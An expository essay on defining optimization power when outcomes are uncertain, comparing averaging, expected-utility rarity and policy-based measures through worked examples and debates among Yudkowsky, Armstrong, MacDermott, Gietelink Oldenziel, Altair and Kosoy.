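# Optimization power and uncertainty about the final state

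## How optimization power is defined, and what it leaves open

Optimization power measures how far a process has moved the world toward states that rank high in some order of preference. A chess program that wins its games has a lot of optimization power over the chessboard, and a thermostat has a little over the temperature of a room. The less likely a result at least as good would have been without the process, the higher the score, which is usually expressed in bits.

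Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed the measure as the foundation of his view of intelligence in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), one of a series of blog posts. He defined intelligence as optimization that works efficiently and across many domains, whereas optimization power can be a score on a single problem.

His definition requires a known result. It gives no single number when a process could leave the world in one of several states by chance, or when an observer has not yet looked at the result. Later writers have proposed several ways to extend it to these cases, and the proposals do not always agree.

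### The definition for a known final state

Calculating optimization power requires a preference ordering and a reference distribution. The preference ordering ranks the possible final states from worse to better, without specifying how much better one is than another. A final state is one complete way things can turn out, with no uncertainty left in it. The reference distribution, p, gives the probability of each final state if the process were absent or inactive.

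From there the steps are short. Rank the final states. Take the state x that the process reached, and add up the reference probabilities of all the states that rank at least as high, including x itself and any ties. This sum is the tail probability of x, or T(x). The optimization power of x is the base-two logarithm of one over the tail probability:

OP(x) = log₂ (1 / T(x))

Yudkowsky's simplest version uses a count as the reference, dividing the number of states at least as good as x by the total number of states. If the states form a continuum, an integral replaces the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that reviews several such measures, uses a default probability distribution in both cases, so a score of two bits means that the default probability of a state at least as good as x was one in four.

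The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In Yudkowsky's example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

For example, suppose there are eight final states, X0 to X7, which are equally likely under the reference distribution and have utilities 0 to 7, respectively.

| State reached | States at least as good | Tail probability | Optimization power (bits) |
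|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

A process that reaches X4 scores 1 bit, because half of the states are at least as good as X4. X6 scores 2 bits and X7 scores 3, the maximum in this set-up. X0 scores 0, because every state is at least as good as the worst one. No state scores below zero, so the measure in this form cannot be used to show that a process has made things worse.

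Optimization power depends on the size of the target, not on the effort needed to hit it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporize the coin and then surround a star with machinery to power its checks that the coin is gone, and it would still score about 1 bit. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song when a computer reads it as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, although a few lines of code solve the first task and the second takes real work. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a searcher who tried random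 strings against a black-box test, and that it looks easy to people because they immediately see a short program that solves it. His reply is fair, but it means that optimization power does not measure difficulty or ingenuity. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, saying he wanted to build a notion of impressiveness out of the simpler notion of optimization. He also did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offered the definition as a standard for judging rougher methods.

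He also treated the score as evidence. It measures how surprised an observer would be by the result if no optimizer were present, so a high score should be strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if chance alone is at work. Suppose that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is right about evidence, which depends on how probable the actual result is under each hypothesis, but the score still describes how good a result is relative to the reference distribution.

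### Adding scores across tasks

Scores add when tasks are independent. For example, a process that reaches the best quarter of states in one task scores 2 bits, and if it reaches the best eighth in another, it scores 3 bits. Without the process, results at least that good in both tasks would have probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, so the combined score is 5 bits.

Adding the scores of two tasks assumes that a joint result counts as at least as good as the one reached only if it is at least as good in each task separately. Suppose instead that the tasks are two copies of the eight-state case and that pairs of results are ranked by total utility. If the process reaches X6 in one task and X7 in the other, the total is 13. Three of the 64 possible pairs reach 13 or more (X6 with X7, X7 with X6, and X7 twice), so the score is log₂ (64/3), or about 4.4 bits, instead of the 5 bits given by the sum.

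Adding bits across runs also has a consequence that one commenter on Yudkowsky's post found odd. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle has 3 bits after the first run and 6 after the second, though it is no better than before. The commenter resolved this by reading the total as the amount of optimization the machine has exerted, and seeking a separate measure of the machine itself.

### Orderings and utility functions

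Optimization power depends only on the utility ranking, so if the utility of X7 rises from 7 to 1,000, X7 still scores 3 bits and X6 still scores 2.

A utility function contains more information than a ranking of final states. It assigns each state a number so that the expected value of the numbers, their average weighted by probability, ranks uncertain prospects as well as certain ones. Its usual basis is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximize the expected value of some such function. The theorem fixes the function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling, so utilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 express the same preferences as 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 24. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a difference of one unit therefore has no meaning by itself, and that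 only ratios of differences are meaningful.

Alex Altair, who was drafting his own account of optimization, gave an example in the discussion of that post where a ranking of states is not enough to tell which of two gambles is better. Five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble leads to B with a probability of 30% and to D with 70%. The other leads to A with 40% and to E with 60%. With evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Changing only E's utility can make either gamble better while leaving the ranking the same. If E is worth 5, the second gamble's expected utility rises to 3.0, and if E is worth 3.5, it falls to 2.1.

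Altair uses "optimization" to mean only that a state moves up an ordering. In his account, utility functions become relevant with agents, which have to choose actions whose results are uncertain. He added that he had worked entirely in deterministic settings, where the problem with gambles does not arise.

### Surprise, entropy and their relatives

Several of the proposals for uncertain results borrow from information theory, and four of its quantities matter here. The simplest is surprise, which is the logarithm of one over an event's probability. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, derives this formula from a few requirements, including that a certain event carries no surprise, that a rarer event carries at least as much as a more common one, and that the surprises of independent events add. Apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets them all.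 Under the eight-state reference distribution, learning that X7 has occurred carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, and so does learning that X4 has occurred, because the two states are equally probable. Optimization power is the surprise of a broader event. For X4, that event is "X4 or better", which has a probability of one half and therefore carries 1 bit.

A distribution's entropy is the average surprise of learning which state occurs, calculated from the distribution's own probabilities. It is 3 bits when the eight states are equally likely, 1 bit for a fair coin flip between X4 and X7, and zero when one state is certain.

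Cross-entropy is the average surprise when states occur with the probabilities of one distribution but their surprise is calculated from another. The achieved distribution q gives the probabilities of the final states given that the process acts. If q is the coin flip between X4 and X7, each result carries 3 bits of surprise under the reference distribution p, so the cross-entropy is 3 bits.

Relative entropy, or KL divergence, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q. The appendix to *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions in sequential clinical trials* (2025) explains the subtraction by describing cross-entropy as the uncertainty already present in a distribution plus an extra amount that comes from using another distribution in its place. Here the relative entropy is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and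 it depends on their order. Exchanging p and q in this example makes it infinite, because p allows six states that q excludes.

None of these quantities depends on the ranking. A coin flip between X0 and X1, the two worst states, has the same entropy, cross-entropy and relative entropy as the flip between X4 and X7.

Yudkowsky compared his score to an entropy, using the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed and whose position nobody knows. Forcing it to the good position takes 1 bit of entropy out of the switch. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that bit must go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat, but nobody has preferences about the photon. If the two positions were equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch also scores 1 bit of optimization power. The two amounts match only when the process reaches the single best of several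 equally likely states. In the eight-state case, a process that is certain to reach X4 removes 3 bits of entropy but scores only 1 bit of optimization power.

### When the final state is uncertain

If the process reaches X4 or X7 with equal chance, the definition gives it no score. X4 would score 1 bit and X7 would score 3, but the coin flip between them is not one of the eight states, so it has no place in the ranking and therefore no tail probability.

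"Equal chance" can also describe two different situations. The process may be random, so that repeated runs from the same start end in X4 about half the time. Or the process may have already settled on one state, and an observer who hasn't looked doesn't know which. In both situations q is half on X4 and half on X7, so a formula that takes only p, q and the preferences as inputs must return the same number. But in the second situation the score is already either 1 bit or 3 bits, and the observer could find out which by looking.

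Uncertainty about what would have happened without the process is a separate matter because it concerns p, the reference distribution. Suppose a process is certain to reach X7, but nobody knows whether, without it, the eight states would have been equally likely or X7 would have occurred about half the time. The score is 3 bits in the first case and about 1 bit in the second. Spread within p does not cause this problem, because a p that gives each state a probability of 1/8 is fully specified, which is all the definition requires of it.

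Real cases mix these. For example, the puzzle-solving machine might sometimes stop at the second-best state, and its owner can only estimate how often from a few runs.

There are four main ways to score the flip between X4 and X7. Average optimization power scores the two states separately and weights the scores by q. Scoring by the rarity of expected utility, which Yudkowsky suggested in a remark about plans, treats the gamble as a whole and starts from the probability of an expected utility at least as high. Distributional measures compare all of q with all of p, for example through relative entropy. Measures of gain use the increase in expected utility over the reference distribution, in some suitable unit, instead of tail probabilities. Another idea is to add a bit for the uncertainty itself, as one would if the score were an entropy.

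## Scoring each final state and averaging the scores

Average optimization power gives the flip between X4 and X7 a score of 2 bits, halfway between X4's 1 bit and X7's 3. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, score an action in this way, by its expected optimization power over the final states it might lead to:

OP(q) = Σ q(x) × OP(x) = Σ q(x) × log₂ (1 / T(x))

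The sum runs over all final states. If q puts all its probability on one state, the formula returns that state's ordinary score, so it extends the original definition without changing it.

A commenter on the post noticed that this average resembles a cross-entropy, except that it uses the surprise of "x or better" instead of the surprise of x alone. This gives the flip 2 bits instead of 3.

### The case for averaging

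Like the original definition, averaging needs only an ordering of the states.

The average is also linear in mixtures. If a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between two programs that average 2 bits and 1 bit, it averages 1.5 bits, and we can calculate this without working out the combined distribution of final states. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that linearity holds exactly when the score of a distribution is the average of scores for single states. They wanted this property because entropy has the same structure.

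Linearity means that, as long as the reference distribution stays fixed, an observer can't expect the score to rise or fall just because more information is coming. Before looking, the observer gives the flip 2 bits. After looking, the score is 1 bit or 3 bits with equal chance, which averages 2. Suppose instead that a hint will leave the observer either 75% or 25% confident of X7, with equal chance. The score will then be 2.5 bits or 1.5 bits, which also averages 2.

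The average can also be used to estimate the total score over many independent runs. If a machine ends in X4 half the time and in X7 half the time, its scores over 1,000 runs will add up to about 2,000 bits.

An ordering of states settles some comparisons between gambles, and averaging the scores gets all of these right. For example, a coin flip between X5 and X7 is at least as likely as one between X4 and X6 to reach any given state or a better one, so it is better under every utility function that fits the ordering. It also has the higher average score, 2.2 bits against 1.5. Problems with averaging arise only for gambles that the ordering can't compare.

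### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, considered and rejected the averaging rule in 2012. He compared the flip between X4 and X7 with getting X6 for certain. Both score 2 bits. He then raised only the utility of X7, to ten trillion, which makes the flip far better than X6. Next he raised the utility of X6 to ten trillion minus one, which makes X6 far better than the flip. Both options still score 2 bits after each change.

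| Utilities | Expected utility of a certain X6 | Expected utility of the flip | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7, as before | 6 | 5.5 | 2 bits |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | 6 | about 5 trillion | 2 bits |
| X6 also raised, to ten trillion minus one | about 10 trillion | about 5 trillion | 2 bits |

Combining the two scores in some way other than averaging would not avoid the objection. Any rule that uses only the ordering, p and q must give the flip the same score in all three rows, because none of those inputs changes. If X6 keeps its 2 bits, a score above 2 for the flip is wrong in the last row and a score below 2 is wrong in the middle row.

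One commenter replied that Armstrong was mixing preferences with utilities, and that there could be two kinds of optimization power, one for each. This is a reasonable answer if the preference-based kind only has to describe how far up the ordering a process gets. But it doesn't help determine which of two processes with uncertain outcomes better satisfies the preferences.

### Three states with utilities 0, 3 and 4

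Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave a simpler counterexample that needs no enormous utilities. In it, averaging reverses the correct order of two actions instead of producing a tie. Three final states have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the reference distribution. One action is certain to reach the state with utility 3. The other has an even chance of reaching the state with utility 0 or the state with utility 4.

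The middle state has a tail probability of 2/3, so the first action scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.585 bits. The best state scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the worst scores 0, so the second action averages 0.792 bits. But the first action has an expected utility of 3, and the second only 2.

This happens because ranking gambles by average optimization power is the same as ranking them by expected utility, with each state's optimization power in place of its utility. Here the optimization powers are 0, 0.585 and 1.585, which put the middle state 37% of the way from the worst to the best, whereas the real utilities put it 75% of the way. Averaging therefore wrongly ranks a gamble between the worst and best states above the certainty of the middle state whenever the chance of the best is between 37% and 75%.

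These stand-in utilities come from the reference distribution. If the worst state had a reference probability of 80% and the other two had 10% each, the middle state would score 2.32 bits and the gamble would average 1.66. That is the right order, but the preferences and the two actions haven't changed. What would have happened without the process may well matter to how much credit it deserves, but it shouldn't affect which of two gambles is better.

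The logarithm also gives rare successes a lot of weight. A process that reaches the worst state 99% of the time and a state worth 1,000 bits the other 1% averages 10 bits, the same as a process that always achieves a one-in-1,024 result. Someone might value these two processes equally, but an ordering of the states is no reason to assume so.

Large changes in utility don't affect the average score if they keep the states in the same order, but a tiny change can affect it by creating a tie. In the eight-state case, a process that reaches X6 scores 2 bits when X5 has a utility of 5.999. If X5 rises to 6, it ties with X6, so the tail probability goes from 2/8 to 3/8 and the score drops to 1.42 bits. This jump and the reversed order each break one of the axioms that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proposed for a measure of optimization. However, they also proved that their main axioms together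 rule out almost every measure except a rescaled gain in expected utility.

### Weighting the tail by utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair the measure by bringing utilities into the tail. The motivation is that reaching the second-best of three states should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The repaired score replaces the tail probability with the share of reference expected utility that comes from states at least as good as x, with utility measured upward from the worst state, w:

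OP_U(x) = log₂ ( Σ p(y) [u(y) − u(w)] / Σ p(y) [u(y) − u(w)] over y at least as good as x )

The upper sum covers all the states. Subtracting u(w) cancels any constant added to the utility function, and taking a ratio cancels any rescaling, so the score is the same for every utility function that expresses the same preferences.

The repair doesn't work. In the three-state case, the worst state contributes nothing to either sum, because its utility above the worst is zero. The middle and best states supply all of the total, so the middle state scores 0 bits whether its utility is 3.99 or 0.01. The best state scores log₂ (7/4), or 0.81 bits, and the gamble averages 0.40. The gamble still scores higher than the certain middle state, so the counterexample still holds.

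Averaging the scores also gives bad results in Armstrong's example. With utilities from 0 to 7, the flip between X4 and X7 now averages 1.17 bits and X6 scores 1.11, although X6 has the higher expected utility. If X7's utility rises to ten trillion, nearly all of the reference expected utility comes from X7, and the score for reaching it falls almost to zero.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave a different reason for abandoning the repair. The repaired score depends on the worst state in the list, even if that state has zero probability with or without the process, so adding an impossible catastrophe to the list can change the score. They argued that this could make the score arbitrarily low, because almost all of the expected utility would then come from avoiding a catastrophe that could not happen anyway.

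The score does depend on the impossible state, as they said, but in the opposite direction. Avoiding the catastrophe adds the same large amount to the weight of every possible state, in both sums. The weights become nearly equal, so the score approaches ordinary optimization power. The table shows the eight-state case when the catastrophe has a utility of minus one million.

| State reached | Ordinary score (bits) | Utility-weighted score | Utility-weighted score with the impossible state added |
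|---|---|---|---|
| X4 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| X6 | 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| X7 | 3 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

This is still a serious fault, because an impossible state nearly doubles the score of X6, and a bad enough one removes the utility weighting altogether.

A commenter on the post suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead, arguing that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than someone who starts with $1,000,000 and does nothing. The reply was that this leads to division by zero. If the starting point is the expected utility under p, the gains and losses relative to it always add up to zero. Another starting point would avoid this, but the score would then depend on which one was chosen and could become negative. Another commenter suggested giving up bits if the measure has to account for how much better one state is than another.

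### Altair's ordering-only view

Altair responded by leaving utilities out, since in his account only agents have to weigh one gamble against another. He gave gradient descent and natural selection as examples of optimization without such weighing. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its error by following the local slope downward. In natural selection, random mutations arise, and some of the organisms that carry them die. Neither process involves deciding whether a 70% chance of one result is worth a 30% chance of another.

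In the deterministic settings he studies, each starting state leads to a single path. Optimization along that path is the score of the later state minus the score of the earlier one. A system gains 1 bit by moving from X4 to X6 and loses 1 bit by moving back.

One commenter suggested that a process without a mind might still have something like a utility function. For example, if a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might measure how strongly the process favours each hole. The commenter acknowledged that it is somewhat circular to define a system's goal by its typical behaviour and then score the system against that goal. Altair replied that he had never needed weights on the ordering, and that "how often" has no meaning for a single path. But he allowed that someone might find a way to describe gradient descent or natural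 selection as calculating an expected utility.

An observer can be uncertain even in a world without chance, because the starting state may be unknown. Altair takes this up in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) by asking how robust a case of optimization is. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns, called glider guns, keep producing small moving patterns called gliders. Altair proposed flipping each cell in turn, running the grid for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders. He expected most flips either not to reduce the count or to reduce it almost to zero, though he had not yet run the test.

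To allow for uncertainty about the starting state, Altair would look at the whole distribution of resulting scores, including its expected value and measures of its spread. So he also averages scores, but to estimate a number the observer doesn't know, because in his view every path has a definite score. Such an estimate doesn't have to rank gambles correctly. The spread also distinguishes the two cases that Armstrong found tied, though it doesn't show which is better. The certain X6 has no spread, and the flip between X4 and X7 has a standard deviation of 1 bit.

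### Whether an ordering is enough

A critic of the ordering-only view argued in 2024 that it is too limited to be of much use, because most real settings are uncertain to anyone studying them. The critic imagined two agents. The first reaches the best state half the time and the third-best half the time. The second reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. An ordering of the states isn't enough to determine which agent does better.

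In the eight-state case, averaging gives the first agent 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. With utilities from 0 to 7, the agents' expected utilities are almost equal, at 6 and 5.98. If X6 is worth 6.9 instead of 6, the second agent is clearly better, at 6.87 against 6, but the averages in bits don't change.

The critic accepted that optimization power can turn an ordering into numbers that can be averaged. But choosing the agent with the highest average is just maximizing an expected value, which the ordering-only view was supposed to avoid. The toolbox draft defines "counterfactual optimization" as the optimization along one path minus the average over a set of starting conditions. The critic pointed out that the amounts subtracted are the same for every agent being compared. Ranking agents by expected counterfactual optimization therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average optimization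 power at the final step, so Armstrong's objection applies to both rankings.

The critic also found a problem in deterministic settings. An ordering ranks individual states, but a path passes through many, so someone has to choose when to measure. If one system goes from X3 to X6 and then falls back to X4, while another stays at X5 throughout, the first is ahead at the middle step and behind at the end. Averaging ranks over time would require distances between them, which an ordering lacks. Requiring every step to be at least as good as the last would exclude any process in which a temporary loss leads to a later gain. Altair answered that he never combines scores across a path, because only the later state matters. This works if the process has a natural end, but otherwise the choice of stopping time is still open.

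Altair's position is consistent as an account of what happened on a particular path. The critic's argument is strongest when people use the measure to choose between systems before they know the results, because they are then choosing between gambles. Even if the uncertainty comes only from not knowing the starting state, they still have to weigh a likely good result against an unlikely better one.

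The debate seems to have gone little further since 2024. The closest follow-up is *Robust Constraint*, an undated and unfinished web essay that proposes a replacement for the idea of optimization power. It argues that the original measure leaves too much open, including how much of space and time the preference ordering covers and whether the system being measured includes the agent. The replacement is a test of whether a set of constraints guarantees a result, meaning that every state the system could be in after a chosen time is at least as good as a chosen standard.

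This test needs only an ordering of the final states and a list of the possible ones, so it can handle uncertainty without averaging. Under this test, the flip between X4 and X7 guarantees only X4. But a process that reaches X7 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and X0 in the other guarantees only X0, so the test ranks it below a process that always reaches X1. The essay mentions adding probabilities as a possible extension but does not work it out.

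## Scoring a plan by how rare its expected utility is

Another way to score a gamble is to calculate its expected utility and then ask how rare it is for a gamble to be that good, instead of scoring each final state and averaging the scores. Yudkowsky suggested this in the sixth of the ten remarks after his definition in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that an observer who knows a utility function, not just a preference ordering, might be able to measure how optimized the plan is rather than the result. The score would depend on how improbably high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans.

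The observer also has to know how likely the plan is to lead to each final state. Yudkowsky mentioned that the observer could learn this by having a better vantage point than the planner or by measuring the consequences repeatedly. One run is not enough, because a process that reached X4 once might reach it every time or only half the time. His seventh remark extends the idea to objects. A Toyota Corolla can count as optimized even if people value the car little for its own sake, because it helps them get other things they want.

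Yudkowsky gave no formula, but the remark translates easily into one. Let m be a measure that gives each plan a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and let EU(q) be the expected utility of a plan that leads to the final states with probabilities q. Then:

OP_plan(q) = log₂ (1 / m(plans with expected utility of at least EU(q)))

This score never ranks a plan above one with higher expected utility. If plan A has higher expected utility than plan B, every plan at least as good as A is also at least as good as B, so A's tail probability is no larger than B's. Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the score, because the plans stay in the same order.

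We can test this score on the three states with utilities 0, 3 and 4, which averaging got wrong. Suppose there are six equally weighted plans. Three each lead to one state for certain, and the other three are coin flips between two states. Their expected utilities are 0, 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. Three of the six plans are at least as good as getting the middle state for certain, so that plan scores 1 bit. Four are at least as good as the flip between the worst and best states, so the flip scores 0.58 bits.

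### Kosoy's measure of policies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has given this idea an exact form. Her definition compares policies instead of plans. A policy is a complete rule for acting, which specifies what an agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) defines the intelligence of a program G as:

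g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)]

Here π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution, G* is the policy the program carries out, and L is a policy's expected loss. Loss is like utility with the sign reversed, so the formula uses the probability of drawing a policy that does at least as well as G*.

The definition involves two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the world affects each policy's expected loss, and the baseline distribution over policies determines how much each policy counts in the comparison. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both, which give more weight to whatever a shorter program can describe. Their framework also allows beliefs that are sets of distributions, so its expected loss is more general than an ordinary average. Kosoy described an earlier version of the measure as essentially Yudkowsky's definition with the policy treated as the outcome,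 as long as the utility function and the beliefs about the world are fixed.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, covers the case where nobody has specified a utility function. The rarity score then needs an extra term, because every policy is perfect according to some utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. One of Kosoy's candidate measures starts with the rarity score and subtracts the length of the shortest description of the utility function and the agent's prior beliefs. It then takes the highest result over all possible utility functions and priors. Suppose a program prints a random string that takes a million bits to describe. If the utility function rewards only this string, the rarity score is about a million bits, but the utility function also takes about a million bits to describe, so the net score is close to zero.

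Kosoy slightly prefers a variant that replaces the rarity score with the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well. The two are related because a simplicity prior gives a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ to a policy that takes k bits to describe. But they can differ when many policies do well. If 1,024 policies do at least as well and each takes 20 bits to describe, the length score is 20 bits, but the policies' combined weight is about 2⁻¹⁰, so the rarity score is only 10 bits. Kosoy left open whether the full measures always agree to within a constant.

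*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that under the preferred variant, no computable policy scores much more than the length of its description, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the description that contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets an infinite score. It plans perfectly under a simplicity prior, but no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for policies in general, because no program can find the shortest description of every object.

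### Armstrong's measure over all mixtures

Armstrong's 2012 attempt also produced infinite scores. He put a uniform measure over all possible mixtures of the eight states, meaning every way of dividing a total probability of 1 among them. The mixture that gives X7 probability 1 is better than all the others, and it is a single point with measure zero, so its score is infinite. Counting a small region around that point makes the score finite, but the score grows without limit as the region shrinks.

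Armstrong then combined this measure with the averaging rule. He imagined a gamble that gives X7 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise X0. Even a tiny share of an infinite score is infinite, so this gamble would score more than getting X6 for certain, although nearly every mixture is better than the gamble. He concluded that no averaging rule could work, and that any mixtures the process could bring about have to be on the list of outcomes from the start. He wasn't comfortable with this conclusion, because on a Bayesian view a mixture only expresses uncertainty about which state will occur and shouldn't be listed as a separate outcome.

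A commenter replied that the infinite score is harmless because nothing in the real world is absolutely certain, so no process would receive it. The commenter proposed ranking the mixtures by expected utility, scoring each one by the share of the measure that is at least as good, and no longer expecting the scores to average. Armstrong's gamble then scores almost nothing, because nearly every mixture has a higher expected utility.

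This works well if the only aim is to rank gambles correctly, but the sizes of the scores are harder to accept. With utilities from 0 to 7, only one mixture in 5,040 has an expected utility of 6 or more, so a certain X6 scores 12.3 bits instead of its original 2. The flip between X4 and X7 scores 8.2 bits. These scores are high because most mixtures spread their probability over all eight states and have expected utilities fairly close to 3.5, so a gamble concentrated on a few good states is rare by comparison.

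Scores also climb very steeply near the maximum expected utility. Once a plan is within 1 of the maximum, each halving of the remaining gap adds 7 bits. A plan that reaches X7 99% of the time and X6 otherwise scores about 59 bits, and raising its reliability to 99.9% brings the score to about 82. That improvement adds 23 bits, almost twice the entire score of a certain X6, but only 0.009 to the expected utility. So avoiding perfect certainty prevents an infinite score, but tiny gains in expected utility near the maximum still add many bits. The 7 is one less than the number of states, so the climb would be steeper still with more states.

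Another commenter suggested starting from the outputs the system can produce instead of from final states. Each output has its own expected utility, so there is no need to list mixtures that no output would bring about. For example, a machine may have one output that leads to X4 and another that leads to X7, but none that leads to each half of the time. Starting from outputs gives a definite list and is probably closer to what Yudkowsky meant by plans. But a machine with two equally weighted outputs can't score more than 1 bit, however good the better output is.

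### A case with 36 plans

A finite list of plans avoids the infinite score and lets us check Armstrong's example by counting. Suppose there are 36 equally weighted plans. Eight of them each lead to a different one of the eight states for certain, and the other 28 each give even chances of two different states, with one plan for each pair.

With utilities from 0 to 7, the flip between X4 and X7 has an expected utility of 5.5. Six of the 36 plans are at least as good: a certain X6, a certain X7, the flip itself, and the flips between X5 and X6, X5 and X7, and X6 and X7. The flip therefore scores log₂ (36/6), or 2.58 bits. Only four plans are at least as good as a certain X6, which scores log₂ (36/4), or 3.17 bits. The table repeats the calculation for the changes in utility that left both options with an average of 2 bits.

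| Utilities | Plans at least as good as a certain X6 | Score of X6 (bits) | Plans at least as good as the flip | Score of the flip (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 4 | 3.17 | 6 | 2.58 |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | 9 | 2.00 | 4 | 3.17 |
| X6 also raised, to ten trillion minus one | 3 | 3.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

The scores now follow the order of expected utility in all three rows. When X7 is worth ten trillion, every flip that includes X7 moves above getting X6 for certain, so the score for X6 drops by more than one bit even though X6's utility hasn't changed.

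The size of a utility affects the scores only by changing the order of the plans. Once X7 is worth more than 12, even the coin flip between X0 and X7 beats a certain X6. The order of the 36 plans is then fixed, so raising X7 from 13 to ten trillion doesn't change any score. If the list included plans with smaller chances of X7, the scores would reflect more of that difference, but no finite list would reflect all of it.

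A drawback of giving up averaging is that the score can rise on average just because the observer looks at the outcome. On this list, a guaranteed X4 scores 1.17 bits and a guaranteed X7 scores 5.17, an average of 3.17, but the flip between them scores 2.58. If the process has already settled on one of the two states, and the observer scores the prospect before looking and the known state afterwards, the score will rise by 0.58 bits on average. Average optimization power doesn't have this problem.

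### What the list of plans adds to the score

Reaching X7 with certainty scored 3 bits under the original definition and scores 5.17 bits with 36 plans. The score rose because the list grew from 8 entries to 36 and X7 is still the best of them, not because the process became better at reaching X7. The next table adds the 56 gambles that lead to one state with 75% probability and another with 25%, as well as Armstrong's uniform measure over all mixtures.

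| Plans in the comparison | Certain X7 (bits) | Certain X6 (bits) | Flip between X4 and X7 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 certain plans only | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 36 plans | 5.17 | 3.17 | 2.58 |
| 92 plans | 6.52 | 3.35 | 2.52 |
| All mixtures | Infinite | 12.30 | 8.21 |

Going from 36 plans to 92 raises the score of a guaranteed X7 by more than one bit and slightly lowers the flip's score. Even describing the states differently can change the scores. If X0 is split into two equally bad states, there are 45 plans instead of 36, and the score of a guaranteed X7 rises to 5.49 bits.

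The formula also no longer includes the reference distribution p. If X7 would have occurred 99% of the time without the process, the original definition assigns about 0.01 bits to a process that reaches it. The score based on the list of 36 plans is still 5.17 bits. This kind of score measures how good a plan is compared with other plans, not how much the process changed the world.

A simplicity prior over policies reduces the freedom to choose a list, because program length determines the weights. That length still depends on the programming language (formally, the universal machine). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that changing the machine shifts Kosoy's preferred score by at most a constant that is the same for every policy. An earlier measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, essentially a policy's expected utility under a simplicity prior, has no comparable guarantee. The constant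 matters little for scores in the thousands of bits, but it could easily exceed every finite score in the table above.

One way to interpret such scores is to imagine a search that draws N plans at random and keeps the best. The best of N draws from a large set has an average tail probability of 1/(N + 1). A plan that yields X6 with certainty is in the top ninth of the 36 plans, so it is about as good as the best plan expected from a search through eight. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed estimating N directly from the result. The observer would calculate how probable the observed final state is for each value of N, allowing for all the plans that might have led to it. This accounts for uncertainty about the plan as well as its results, because X7 might come from a reliable plan or a lucky coin flip. But the estimate still needs a distribution over plans.

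### Comparing expected utility with single final states

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed comparing the expected utility after optimization with the utilities that might have occurred under the reference distribution. This measure doesn't require a list of plans. If these utilities follow a normal distribution and the process raises expected utility by one standard deviation, the reference probability of doing at least that well is about 0.158, so the score is about 2.7 bits. The commenter noted that adding irrelevant states or splitting a state in two would not affect the score.

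The reply was that this is the same as Yudkowsky's definition, because it uses only the order of the states, and the commenter accepted the correction. The reply is right for a known final state but not for a gamble, because a gamble's expected utility depends on how large the utilities are. The flip between X4 and X7 has an expected utility of 5.5, and two of the eight states are at least that good, so it scores 2 bits. If X7 is instead worth ten trillion, the flip has an expected utility of about five trillion. Only X7 is at least that good, so the score rises to 3 bits even though the order of the states hasn't changed.

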